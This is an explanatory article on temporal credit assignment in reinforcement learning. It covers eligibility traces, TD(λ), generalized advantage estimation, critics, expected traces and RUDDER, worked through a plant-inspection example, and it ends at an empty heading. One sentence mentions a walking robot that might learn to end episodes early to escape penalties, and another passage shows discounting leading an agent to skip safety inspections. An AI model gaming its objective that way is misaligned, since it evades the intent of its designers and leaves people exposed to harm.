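# Assigning blame for delayed harms to the earlier decisions that caused them

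## What it means to blame an earlier decision for a later harm

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which of a learning system's decisions caused a later outcome. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour from the rewards and penalties that follow its actions. Assigning blame for a bad outcome, such as a crash or a patient's death, uses the same mathematics as assigning credit for a good one, with the sign reversed.

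Marvin Minsky named this the credit-assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He asked how a machine should divide the credit for winning or losing a chess game among the many decisions made along the way. Splitting the credit equally works only when the decisions are nearly independent, and machines of that sort solve only easy problems. As a warning, Minsky described a system built by Friedberg that wrote 64-instruction computer programs at random, ran them, and made each instruction in a successful program more likely to recur in the same place. It learned to solve a few extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought the credit assignment was at fault, because a program works through groups of instructions acting together and Friedberg's system rewarded instructions one by one.

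Reinforcement learning has four main ways of assigning blame to earlier decisions. Eligibility traces keep a fading record of recent decisions and spread the blame among them. Learned critics predict the outcome and pass changes in the prediction back to earlier decisions. Return decomposition divides the final outcome into a share for each step. Hindsight credit assignment compares how likely an action was beforehand with how likely it looks once the outcome is known.

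### Basic terms

A reinforcement learner, or agent, meets its environment one step at a time. At step $t$ it observes a state $s_t$, a description of the situation, and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward $r_t$. The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = P(a_t = a \mid s_t = s)$$

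Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. A complete run is called a trajectory, or episode. A harm usually enters the sum as a negative reward, though designers of safety tasks often count it separately as a cost and limit its expected total.

The other quantities are standard, and Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give them in much this form. The return is the sum of rewards over the rest of the episode:

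$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, scales a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a harm 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as the same harm would now, and at $\gamma = 1$, delay makes no difference.

The state value is the return that a policy can expect from a state, and the action value is the return it can expect if it first takes a given action there:

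$$V(s) = E[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q(s,a) = E[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

Their difference is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

An agent rarely knows these values and has to estimate them. A Monte Carlo estimate averages whole observed returns. A critic, or value function, is a learned estimate, often a neural network, and many methods train it on the temporal-difference error, the change in its prediction from one step to the next plus the reward received in between:

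$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

### The inspection example

An agent runs an industrial plant. At step 0 it either skips a safety inspection or carries it out, each with probability 0.5. The next 100 steps are routine, and the agent's actions during them have no effect. At the end of the last step, the plant explodes with probability 0.2 if the agent skipped the inspection and 0.02 if it carried it out. An explosion gives a reward of −100, and all other rewards are zero. There is no discounting, and the state includes the choice made at step 0.

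Skipping therefore has an action value of 0.2 × (−100) = −20, and inspecting has an action value of −2. The state value at step 0 is the average of the two, −11, so the advantage is −9 for skipping and +9 for inspecting. Every routine action has an advantage of zero, so a method that finds the early cause should assign all the blame to step 0.

Suppose the critic is perfect and, in one run, the agent skips and the plant explodes. At step 0 the critic's prediction falls from −11 to −20, a temporal-difference error of −9. The error is zero through the routine steps. At the explosion the reward is −100 where the critic predicted −20, so the error is −80. The starting value and the errors add up to the return (−11 − 9 − 80 = −100). *Skill or Luck?* (2024) develops this kind of split, dividing the return into a part that the agent caused and a part outside its control. On that reading, the agent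 caused the −9, and the −80 is bad luck. The larger error comes when the harm becomes visible, a hundred steps after the only decision that mattered.

### Three things that blame can mean

Someone who blames the explosion on the skipped inspection may mean that skipping raised the expected harm. In this example, the expected return is 18 points lower after skipping than after inspecting, and this is true whether or not the plant then explodes. Most credit assignment methods are meant to estimate this difference, or something close to it, because they work with expected returns.

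Researchers disagree about whether this difference should be called causal. *Skill or Luck?* treats the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the return. Pignatelli and colleagues describe action values as statistical correlations, and find an element of causality in only two of the ten measures of influence they compare. The disagreement doesn't matter for the inspection example. The agent in effect flips a coin at step 0, so no hidden factor can have influenced both its choice and the explosion, and the 18 points are a real effect. But when agents or doctors chose for reasons that nobody recorded, those reasons may also have influenced the outcome, so the difference may not be a real effect.

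The speaker may instead mean that skipping the inspection caused this particular explosion. Philosophers call this actual causation. If the agent skips the inspection at 100 plants, about 20 explode. Had it inspected all of them, about 2 would have exploded, so skipping caused at least 18 of the 20 explosions. We can't tell from the averages which ones. Two of the plants may have had a flaw that no inspection would have found. Skipping has an advantage of −9 at those plants too, even though they would have exploded anyway.

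*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates the same gap with a friendly football match. Alice, who is new in town, plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. A simple learning rule makes everything Alice did in the match more likely next time. Comparing the result with what she expected beforehand does not help much, because she knew nothing about Megan and put the odds of winning at 50%. If the expectation also accounts for Megan's strength, which Alice learned during the game and did not influence, a win becomes nearly certain and Alice's credit for it shrinks to almost nothing.

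Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) state in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* that an advantage cannot capture what would have happened in one specific trajectory. Their alternative starts from the run that occurred, replaces some of its actions, and keeps the original random events wherever the altered run still matches the original. They also set four requirements for causal credit: it must be zero for actions that did not cause the outcome, nonzero for actions that did, larger for actions with larger effects, and larger for actions compared with a more probable alternative.

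Finally, blame can mean identifying the step that best predicts the harm. Suppose the plant also has a pressure gauge that turns red at step 99 in every run that is about to explode. When it turns red, the expected return drops by 80, from −20 to −100, compared with a drop of 9 at step 0. A method that looks for the largest change in expected return will pick the gauge, even though the gauge caused nothing. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, argues that researchers should not merge predictive value and causal contribution into a single number called credit.

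### Blame relative to habit

Because the advantage compares an action with the policy's own usual behaviour, it depends on the agent's habits as well as on the danger. In the inspection example the action values stay at −20 and −2 whatever the agent usually does, but the state value moves:

| How often the agent skips | State value | Advantage of skipping | Advantage of inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
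| 1% | −2.18 | −17.82 | +0.18 |
| 50% | −11 | −9 | +9 |
| 99% | −19.82 | −0.18 | +17.82 |

A careful agent that skips an inspection once gets 99 times as much blame as a habitually careless agent that does the same thing, even though both add the same risk. The careless agent's carelessness is reflected almost entirely in the praise it gets when it does inspect, which happens once in a hundred runs.

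This also affects learning. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy in proportion to the advantages of the actions it takes. In the common set-up where the policy holds one adjustable score per action, the average push against skipping equals the probability of skipping times the size of its advantage. That push is 4.5 for an agent that skips half the time and about 0.18 for the careless agent, so the worst habit gets a correction about 25 times weaker. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) describes a related weakness, which is that most methods give credit only to actions the agent took. Some hindsight methods can also credit the alternatives, which is attractive where trying them would be dangerous or unethical.

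Credit can also be measured against behaviour other than the agent's own habit. Li and colleagues computed credit for one successful 13-step run in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. With a randomly moving agent as the baseline, nearly every step received similar credit. With a navigator that takes the shortest path and ignores walls as the baseline, the steps after the door received about zero, because the navigator would have taken them too. The credit went to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the navigator would have got wrong. Neither answer is wrong, but Zhang concludes that a claim about credit should name both the alternative action and the behaviour that follows it. For example, skipping an inspection may be harmless if the agent always makes up for it later.

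### Why late harms are hard to trace

Pignatelli and colleagues name three difficulties, and a late harm can suffer from all of them.

The most obvious difficulty is delay. Sometimes an early action matters only if the right later actions follow it, as a key is useful only to someone who goes on to open the door. In other cases the outcome appears late and the decisions in between make no difference. The inspection example is purely of the second kind, and a method has to ignore a hundred irrelevant steps to get it right. Many methods instead treat closeness in time as a sign of influence, which puts the blame on whatever the agent was doing just before the explosion. As Schubert notes, a single wrong action can also lower the credit given to every correct action before it.

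Low influence is a separate problem from delay, although researchers often confuse the two. Even an immediate harm is hard to trace if the agent's choices barely affect it. One measure of influence is how much knowing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the return. In the inspection example, there is about half a bit of uncertainty over whether the plant will explode, and learning whether the agent skipped the inspection removes only 0.07 of a bit. Returns after skipping have a standard deviation of 40, while the mean returns of the two actions differ by 18, so it takes about two dozen runs of each action before the measured difference is two standard errors from zero. If both explosion probabilities were a thousand times smaller, as they might be in a well-run plant, it would take about 27,000 runs of each.

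The remaining difficulty is that many routes may lead to the same outcome, so that no single decision determines it. This often helps an agent that only has to reach a goal, but it can leave someone tracing a harm with no decision to blame. Suppose that a plant has two inspections, that either one is enough to cut the risk from 0.2 to 0.02, and that the agent always makes both. Skipping either one alone then has an advantage of zero, because the other still happens, yet skipping both raises the risk by 18 percentage points. Li and colleagues criticise the advantage on this ground too, since it does not capture what an action could do under different choices at other steps.

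### What each kind of evidence can show

The most direct test of blame is to restore the state before the decision and try the other action. Zhang proves that if both branches start from the same restored state and continue under the same rules, the average difference between their returns is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. Logged data that meet strict conditions are the next best evidence, followed by simulated alternatives, which are only as good as the model behind them. The weakest evidence is predictions and scores that nobody has checked against an intervention.

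Mathematical proofs can establish what a method estimates under stated assumptions. However, a method may provably leave the best policy unchanged and still blame the wrong steps, so Li and colleagues prove separately that their method preserves the best policy and that it meets their four requirements. Controlled experiments can directly test whether a method blames the right action, because the experimenter built the environment and knows which action was responsible. It remains unclear how well the results carry over to messier tasks.

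Simulated safety tasks and training runs with language-model agents mostly measure how fast or how well an agent learns, which is weak evidence about which decisions were blamed. In the inspection example, a method that penalises all 101 actions equally after every explosion will still teach the agent to inspect, because over many runs the penalties on the routine actions average out. An agent may also learn faster because it explores better. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish exploration, which finds a success for the first time, from credit assignment, which learns from it, but they acknowledge that the two are often hard to separate in experiments. Simulators allow exact reruns. Rerunning a language-model agent is harder, because feeding the same text back into the model does not restore the website or database it was working on.

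Researchers cannot rerun the cases in hospital records. To read an effect from the records, they need cases of both treatments among comparable patients, and they have to assume that nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Without that assumption, it can be impossible to know even the direction of the effect, as Zhang shows with a construction that also applies to the plant. Suppose that the agent inspects whenever a warning lamp is on and skips the inspection whenever it is off, that the log omits the lamp, and that no plant ever explodes. The log would be the same whether every inspection prevented an explosion, or the inspections were useless and inspecting the plants where the lamp was off would have set off explosions.

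Failure logs in which people marked the decisive step come closest to showing which decision caused a particular harm. They show which step human judges blamed, and agreement with those judges is useful, but a mark is evidence of a cause only if someone reruns the task from that step with a different action and the failure goes away.

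## What theory says about eligibility traces and learned critics

Eligibility traces and learned critics both work with the temporal-difference error $\delta_t$. A trace sets how much of each error reaches earlier steps. A critic affects which steps have errors, because a harm it has already predicted causes no error when it arrives.

### Traces and TD(λ)

One-step temporal-difference learning, or TD(0), corrects only the prediction for the state that the agent has just left:

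$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one error changes a prediction. If the critic's predictions all start at zero and the plant explodes, TD(0) lowers the prediction for the last routine step and leaves the predictions for the hundred earlier steps unchanged.

TD(λ), which Richard Sutton published in 1988, also corrects earlier states. It keeps a number $z_t(s)$, the eligibility trace, for every state. At each step it shrinks all the traces by the factor $\gamma\lambda$, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, and then corrects every state in proportion to its trace:

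$$z_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, z_{t-1}(s) + \mathbf{1}[s = s_t], \qquad \Delta V(s) = \alpha\, z_t(s)\, \delta_t$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[s = s_t]$ is 1 for the current state and 0 for every other, and $\Delta V(s)$ is the correction to the prediction. The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. A state that the agent left $k$ steps ago and has not revisited has a trace of $(\gamma\lambda)^k$. Traces for actions work the same way, with one number for each state-action pair.

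This procedure is called the backward view, because each new error travels back to earlier states. There is also a forward view, which starts from one state and looks ahead. Define the $n$-step return as the next $n$ rewards plus the critic's prediction for the state that follows them:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

The $\lambda$-return is an average of these, in which the $n$-step return has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$. To see that the two views agree, write each $n$-step return as a sum of errors. The predictions in between cancel, which leaves

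$$G_t^{(n)} - V(s_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\delta_{t+n-1}$$

The error $i$ steps ahead appears in every return longer than $i$ steps, and the weights of those returns add up to $\lambda^i$. The average is therefore

$$G_t^{\lambda} - V(s_t) = \sum_{i \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^i\, \delta_{t+i}$$

The backward view gives the same total, since a state's trace is $(\gamma\lambda)^i$ when the error $i$ steps later arrives. Daley, Machado and White (2024) explain in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* that the match is exact if the predictions and the learning rate stay fixed while the corrections accumulate. If the program changes its predictions during the episode, the totals generally differ a little.

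In the inspection example, suppose that the critic starts at zero, the agent skips the inspection and the plant explodes. There is no discounting, so the only error is −100 at the last step, and the traces alone decide who gets the blame:

| λ | Weight on the first choice | Weight on the last routine step | First choice's share of all blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.000027 | 1 | 0.00027% |
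| 0.99 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.57% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99% |

At λ = 0.9, the last 22 steps receive 90% of the blame. At λ = 1, the first choice and every routine step all get full weight, so the first choice receives 1/101 of the blame. No setting gives it a larger share, because a trace never gives an early step more weight than a later one unless the agent returns to the same state.

Some newer related methods have the same limit. *Eligibility propagation*, for example, uses traces to train networks with memory, using a fixed amount of computation per step. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that the decay of the trace still limits how far back it can reach.

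### The same weights in policy learning

TD(λ) trains a critic. An agent that learns a policy directly also needs an estimate of each action's advantage, and Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, derived one with the same weights. They start from the fact that the error $\delta_t$ is itself an unbiased estimate of the advantage if the critic is correct. Adding the next $k-1$ errors, suitably discounted, gives an estimate that relies more on observed rewards and less on the critic. Averaging these estimates over all $k$, again with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, gives

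$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At λ = 0 this estimate is the one-step error, and at λ = 1 it is the observed return minus the critic's prediction. The estimate at λ = 1 is correct on average however bad the critic is, apart from the effect of discounting, but it contains all the noise of the return. A lower λ reduces noise and introduces bias only if the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than noise because more data reduces noise but not bias.

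In experiments that trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk, the best results came with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. At those settings, a prediction error 100 steps after an action counts for between 0.6% and 22% of its size when the action is evaluated. This works for a walking robot because it usually falls soon after a bad step. For longer delays, assigning blame to earlier actions depends mostly on the critic.

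### How a critic carries blame back

Suppose now that the critic is perfect and that its input includes the choice at step 0. As before, a run in which the agent skips and the plant explodes has an error of −9 at step 0 and −80 at the last step. Generalized advantage estimation turns these errors into the following values:

| λ | Step 0 | Step 90 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 0 | −80 |
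| 0.9 | −9.002 | −27.9 | −80 |
| 1 | −89 | −80 | −80 |

Over many runs in which the agent skips, every row averages to −9 at step 0 and zero elsewhere, because four runs in five end without an explosion, and their last error of +20 cancels the −80 in the fifth. On average, then, a correct critic puts all the blame on the early cause. But in any one run that ends badly, the largest blame falls on the step where the harm became visible, unless λ is 1, when it falls about equally on every step.

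With λ = 0 and a correct critic, skipping also gets −9 in every run, whether or not the plant explodes, so the agent no longer has to wait for accidents to learn which choice was worse. Schulman and colleagues describe this with a response function, which measures how much an action changes the expected reward at each later step. For skipping, the response is zero for 100 steps and then −9. Replacing the rewards with a correct critic's errors moves the −9 to the moment of the choice and makes the response zero at every later step.

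The benefit depends on which signals the critic has learned to use for its predictions. If its input includes the pressure gauge that turns red at step 99, the error of −80 moves only one step earlier, which is still 99 steps from the cause. A critic can also overfit its data. If it had memorised this run, it would predict −100 from the start, all its errors would be zero, and no action would get any blame. Schulman and colleagues avoid an extreme version of this by updating the policy before they update the critic on the same runs.

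### When the critic's input omits the decision

Now suppose the critic's input shows only the step number and the routine readings, which are the same whether or not the agent inspected. Its best prediction is −11 throughout, the average of −20 and −2. The errors at step 0 and all the routine steps are zero. When the plant explodes, the entire error of −89 occurs at the last step.

The last error still reflects the choice, averaging −9 over the runs in which the agent skipped and +9 over the runs in which it inspected. But this error appears a hundred steps after the choice, and only λ can carry it back that far. At λ = 1, skipping is credited with its correct average of −9. At λ = 0.9 it is credited with −0.00024, which is about 38,000 times too small, and at λ = 0 it gets no credit however many runs the agent completes. Here λ determines whether the agent can learn to inspect at all, whereas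 with a perfect critic it affects only noise.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes the same failure in a small example where two actions lead to different states that look alike. A critic that bootstraps, meaning that it trains its predictions on its own later predictions, averages over the two states and never learns that the actions differ. Monte Carlo estimates do capture the difference, but they also include all the unrelated random rewards that the agent collects between the choice and its outcome. Harutyunyan and colleagues object more generally that TD(λ) uses time as its only measure of relevance. In response, they propose a method that reasons back from the outcome.

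Disagreement between the two kinds of estimate can be a sign that the agent does not observe the full state. In the inspection example, one-step learning with the limited input gives both actions a value of −11, while Monte Carlo estimates give −20 for skipping and −2 for inspecting. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) prove that this gap is zero if the agent observes the full state, and almost always nonzero in a broad class of problems where it does not. Their example is a T-shaped maze. The colour of the starting square always indicates which way to turn at the far end, but when the agent gets there it sees only the junction. A one-step critic therefore learns that each turn succeeds half the time.

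The gap shows that the input lacks something, but it does not identify the missing fact or the decision behind it. Allen and colleagues give the agent a memory and train it to shrink the gap. In the plant, one bit of memory recording whether the agent inspected would make the limited critic perfect. Allen and colleagues' agents often collected more reward with this extra training and never less, but these results do not directly show which decisions the agents came to blame.

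### How long the learning takes

A critic must learn its predictions before it can be used to assign blame to earlier decisions. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018) concludes that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs grows exponentially with the delay. The theorem assumes that all values start at zero, the only reward comes at the end of the episode, and the learning rate is below 1. With one-step learning, the value $i$ steps before the end cannot change until episode $i$, and its first change is only $\alpha^{i+1}$ times the final reward. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first correction to the value of skipping in the inspection example would be about $10^{-99}$. An eligibility trace also fades exponentially, by a factor of $(\gamma\lambda)^k$ after $k$ steps.

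The theorem gives the size of the first correction, however, and later ones add to it. Every run in which the agent skips passes through the same hundred states, so the predictions can move back along this one path, run after run. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, the average prediction for skipping gets halfway to −20 after this many runs in which the agent skips:

| Method | Runs to get halfway |
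|---|---|
| One-step learning (λ = 0) | about 1,000 |
| λ = 0.9 | about 100 |
| λ = 1 | about 7 |

The middle row shows how blame can still reach an early decision whose trace weight is only 0.000027. At λ = 0.9, a correction draws on predictions about ten steps ahead on average. Each run carries the blame back a short way, the critic stores it, and later runs carry it further. This works only if the critic's input distinguishes the runs in which the agent skipped, since otherwise the stored predictions mix the outcomes of both choices.

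Arjona-Medina and colleagues make their claim about agents that take a different random path each time, and so rarely return to the states that were assigned blame in earlier runs. The claim doesn't cover a constant learning rate on one repeated path. They also cite an earlier result that learning is exponentially slow if the learning rate at the $i$-th update is $1/i$, a natural choice because it gives every run equal weight in the average. With that rate, one-step learning in the inspection example would need about $10^{43}$ runs to get halfway, even though every run follows the same path. Learning can therefore be exponentially slow, but how slow depends on the learning rate and on how often the agent's paths repeat, as well as on the delay.

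Monte Carlo estimates avoid this slow propagation by using the whole observed return, but they are noisy. The variance of the return after an action is the variance that arises at that step plus the average variance of everything that follows. Without discounting, randomness at the end of an episode carries back to earlier steps at full strength. After skipping, the return has a variance of 1,600 at each of the hundred routine steps, all of it due to whether the plant explodes at the end.

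A second theorem in *RUDDER* shows how many earlier estimates one such source of late randomness can affect. It assumes that each state records the time step, that states at successive steps are randomly connected, and that each state has few possible predecessors compared with the number of states at the previous step. If a state has $c$ predecessors on average, the number of affected estimates at first exceeds $c^k$ for a delay of $k$ steps. For example, if each state has two predecessors, a delay of 20 steps can affect more than a million estimates. Once the randomness has reached nearly every state at a given step, the number grows only linearly.

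In the plant, each routine state has a single predecessor, so the number of affected estimates grows by one per step from the start. The theorem also counts every affected estimate equally. But the late noise affects each estimate in proportion to the chance of reaching the noisy state, so many of a million affected estimates may hardly change.

### Why traces favour recent steps

The assumption that recent actions deserve more credit is called the recency heuristic, and for a late harm it looks like a mistake. Daley and colleagues defend it on the ground that a critic may fail to learn correct values without it. They consider every estimate of the form

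$$\hat{G}_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{i \ge 0} h_i\, \gamma^i\, \delta_{t+i}$$

where $h_i$ is the weight on the error $i$ steps later. The weak form of the heuristic requires only that the weights are never negative and never rise as the delay grows. They prove that, once the weights are scaled so that $h_0 = 1$, this condition holds exactly when the estimate is an average of $n$-step returns with no negative weights. Learning from such an average converges to the correct values under the usual conditions on the learning rate. If a weight rises with delay, some $n$-step return gets a negative weight, and learning may diverge.

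Their counterexample has two states and no rewards, so both true values are zero. At each step the agent stays put with probability 0.4 and switches states with probability 0.6, and γ is 0.9. The rule corrects each state using only the error from the following step. Suppose the predictions are +1 and −1. The state at +1 has an average error of −1.18, which would correctly pull its prediction down. But the following step is usually in the other state, where the average error is +1.18, so on average the rule pushes the +1 up by 0.21 times the learning rate, and the predictions move apart without limit.

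A similar rule fails in the inspection example. Because the harm comes 100 steps after the choice, this rule corrects each state's prediction using only the error 100 steps later. Nothing happens 100 steps after the last routine step, so its prediction stays at zero. Every explosion therefore causes an error of −100, and the prediction for skipping falls past −20 and never stops falling.

This defence is narrow. The theorem's condition, that weights never rise, is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Equal weights also meet it, so in an episode of limited length the theorem covers λ = 1 as well as λ = 0.9, and it gives no reason to think that recent actions cause more harm. Daley and colleagues also prove that a long tail of weights does not raise the worst-case bound on the variance, provided the guaranteed speed of convergence stays the same. In a random walk over 19 states, weights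 that fell in steps led to better predictions than smoothly falling ones, apparently because they had a longer tail. Daley and colleagues accept that a known, fixed delay could in principle justify other weights, especially when the agent cannot observe the full state, but they think that using the delay would probably require a different kind of learning signal.

Some models of the brain use a trace that peaks at a known delay. *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces* (Raharison Ralambomihanta, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that passes each event through a chain of decaying stores, so that the event's trace rises and then falls. More stores make the peak narrower. With ten stores and a peak at 100 steps, the last routine steps before an explosion would get almost no weight, but a step 70 steps before the explosion would still get 60% as much weight as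 the first choice, 100 steps before it.

In their setting, unlike the plant's, the error belongs to one moment and arrives late by a known amount. For most harms, nobody knows the delay in advance. In their reinforcement learning tests, only the policy learned from delayed errors. The critic learned without delay, so they avoided the kind of critic that Daley and colleagues show can diverge. Even so, on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, their agents scored at most half as much as agents with a perfect memory of the delay.

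### Blaming every route to the harm

An ordinary trace blames only what the agent did in the current run. van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues (2020), in *Expected Eligibility Traces*, replace it with the average trace over all the ways the agent tends to reach the current state:

$$\bar{z}(s) = E[z_t \mid s_t = s]$$

where $z_t$ is the whole set of traces at step $t$. Suppose that an agent collects a key, opens a door and finds a reward. An ordinary trace credits collecting that key. The expected trace also credits collecting the spare key, which the agent has used in other runs to open the same door.

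The same would happen with blame. If skipping any one of an inspection's 50 checks led to the same unsafe state, a single explosion would lower the value of all 50 omissions, each in proportion to how often the agent makes it. van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if the state contains everything relevant to the future, the average correction is the same as with ordinary traces and the variance is equal or lower. The variance is strictly lower wherever the path to a state varies and the errors there are not always zero.

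*Selective Credit Assignment* (2022) describes the credit that expected traces assign as counterfactual, in contrast to the trajectory-based credit of ordinary traces. "Counterfactual" has a weaker meaning here than in actual causation. An expected trace averages over what the agent might have done before reaching the state, but it does not estimate what would have happened in this run if the agent had acted differently.

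Expected traces make no difference in the basic inspection example. Only one path leads to the last routine state after skipping the inspection, so the expected trace is the same as the ordinary one, and at λ = 0.9 the first choice still has a weight of 0.000027. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) makes the more general criticism that expected traces keep the recency heuristic of ordinary traces.

If the state does not show whether the agent inspected, expected traces assign blame less accurately than ordinary ones. Half of the runs that reach the last step began with skipping and half with inspecting, so the average trace is the same for both choices. After an explosion, the method therefore blames both choices equally, even at λ = 1, where an ordinary trace would blame only the skipped inspection. van Hasselt and colleagues acknowledge that expected traces can introduce bias in such cases, and they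 offer a setting η that mixes the two kinds of trace. For a critic that is a weighted sum of input features, they prove under a mild technical condition that the mixture reaches the same final predictions as ordinary TD(λ) with λ multiplied by η. A fully expected trace has η = 0, so its final predictions match those of one-step learning, which cannot link a later harm to a choice that the state does not show.

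### Harms that never enter the signal

The example so far has not discounted the explosion. Discounting can remove almost all of a late harm from the objective, leaving little for a trace or a critic to assign to earlier decisions. At γ = 0.99, a harm 1,000 steps ahead counts for 0.99^1000 of its size, or about 0.00004. With this discounting and 1,000 routine steps instead of 100, the values of skipping and inspecting would differ by about 0.0008 instead of 18. If skipping saved even 0.001, the agent would then maximize its objective by skipping every time.

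A more accurate critic does not correct for discounting, because even a perfect critic of discounted returns gives the delayed harm little weight. Schulman and colleagues treat discounting as a way to reduce noise in a problem whose true objective has no discount. In that setting, a λ below 1 causes no bias if the critic is accurate, but a γ below 1 causes bias regardless. As a rule of thumb, discounting drops effects that come much later than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. With γ = 0.999, the explosion after 1,000 steps would keep 37% of its weight, but the estimate would also include more noise from the distant future. Methods that count safety costs separately face the same tradeoff when they discount those costs.

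The return leaves out any harm that happens after the episode ends. In the standard definition given by Pignatelli and colleagues, an episode ends when the agent reaches a state that it never leaves and that always gives a reward of zero, and the return includes only the rewards up to that point. Suppose the program running the plant stops each episode after 50 routine steps. Then no recorded run contains an explosion, every return is zero, and skipping looks as good as inspecting. Setting both γ and λ to 1 doesn't change this, and neither does a critic that predicts these returns perfectly.

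An agent can also have a reason to end an episode early. Schulman and colleagues penalized their walking robot slightly for effort and impact, and ended an episode whenever its body dropped below a set height. They added a constant bonus for every step because the robot might otherwise have learned to end episodes as quickly as possible to escape the penalties.

If a run is only interrupted, a program can add the critic's prediction for the state where it stopped, as Harutyunyan and colleagues do when they cut a run short. In the plant example, a prediction of −20 at step 50 would restore the full difference between skipping and inspecting. But the critic could learn that value only from runs long enough for plants to explode.

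## What theory says about dividing the final outcome among earlier steps

Critics propagate blame backward one prediction at a time. Return decomposition instead trains a model to predict a completed episode's total return from what happened in it, then divides that total among the steps. The best-known such method is RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed alongside their proofs about slow learning.

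### How RUDDER divides a return

RUDDER assumes that there is no discounting and that the whole reward arrives at the end of the episode. It trains an LSTM, a neural network with a memory that reads a sequence one element at a time, on finished episodes. After each step $t$, the network predicts the return of the whole episode from what has happened so far. If $g_t$ is this prediction, RUDDER pays each step the change in it:

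$$h_t = g_t - g_{t-1}, \qquad g_{-1} = 0$$

These rewards add up to the last prediction, $g_T$. The actual return $G$ usually differs from it, because the network is imperfect or the outcome is partly due to chance. RUDDER therefore adds the remainder, $G - g_T$, as an extra reward after the last step, which keeps the episode's total unchanged. The agent then learns from these new rewards instead of the original reward.

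In the inspection example, a perfect network predicts −20 as soon as the agent skips, so skipping receives −20. The prediction doesn't change during the routine steps, so they receive nothing. The remainder is assigned at the end, and is −80 if the plant explodes and +20 if it doesn't. These remainders average to zero, so the agent can learn the value of skipping from the reward at step 0 alone. Inspecting likewise receives −2. A perfect critic's error for skipping was −9 because the critic started from −11, whereas RUDDER starts from zero. Both methods put skipping 18 points below inspecting.

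Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose an LSTM because it can hold its prediction steady until something relevant happens. A network without memory has to estimate the expected return afresh at every step, so small errors look like changes in that return. If such a network's predictions for the plant had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the false credit and blame given to the hundred routine steps would nearly cancel in total. But their sizes would add up to about 113 points, more than five times the 20 points blamed on skipping.

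RUDDER also trains the network more often on episodes that it predicted badly. This helps with rare accidents but can distort the blame. If training used each run with an explosion four times as often as each run without one, and didn't correct for this, the network would predict −50 after skipping instead of −20. The remainder would bring the rewards back to the correct total, but the reward at step 0 would still be wrong.

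### What the theorems guarantee

*RUDDER* proves in its first theorem that redistributing reward within episodes does not change which policies are best, as long as each episode's total stays the same. A policy's expected return is the average total of the episodes it produces, so if no total changes, the ranking of policies stays the same.

This holds only without discounting. When γ is below 1, a penalty counts for more at an earlier step, so moving it changes the objective. That change can be an improvement when the harm comes late. If RUDDER first moves the expected harm to step 0, the difference between skipping and inspecting stays at 18, no matter how long the delay is.

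Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every step, the payments still to come are zero on average. Their second theorem shows that this happens exactly when the expected payment for each step is the difference between consecutive action values:

$$E[h_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, a_t] = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Here $Q$ is the action value under the original, delayed reward. A network with no prediction error meets this condition. "Optimal" means only that no expected harm is still delayed, and it applies to one policy at a time. If the policy changes, the action values may change too, and the network then has to relearn them.

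By the third theorem, if we average over all the runs in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the redistributed reward for that step under an optimal redistribution is $Q(s,a)$ minus an amount that depends only on the state. Comparing these averages for the actions available in one state therefore gives the correct advantages. In the plant, the redistributed rewards of −20 and −2 are 9 points below and above their average, which matches the advantages of the two actions. The agent can judge each decision by its own redistributed reward, as if every step were a separate one-step problem.

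### When the damage shows before the end

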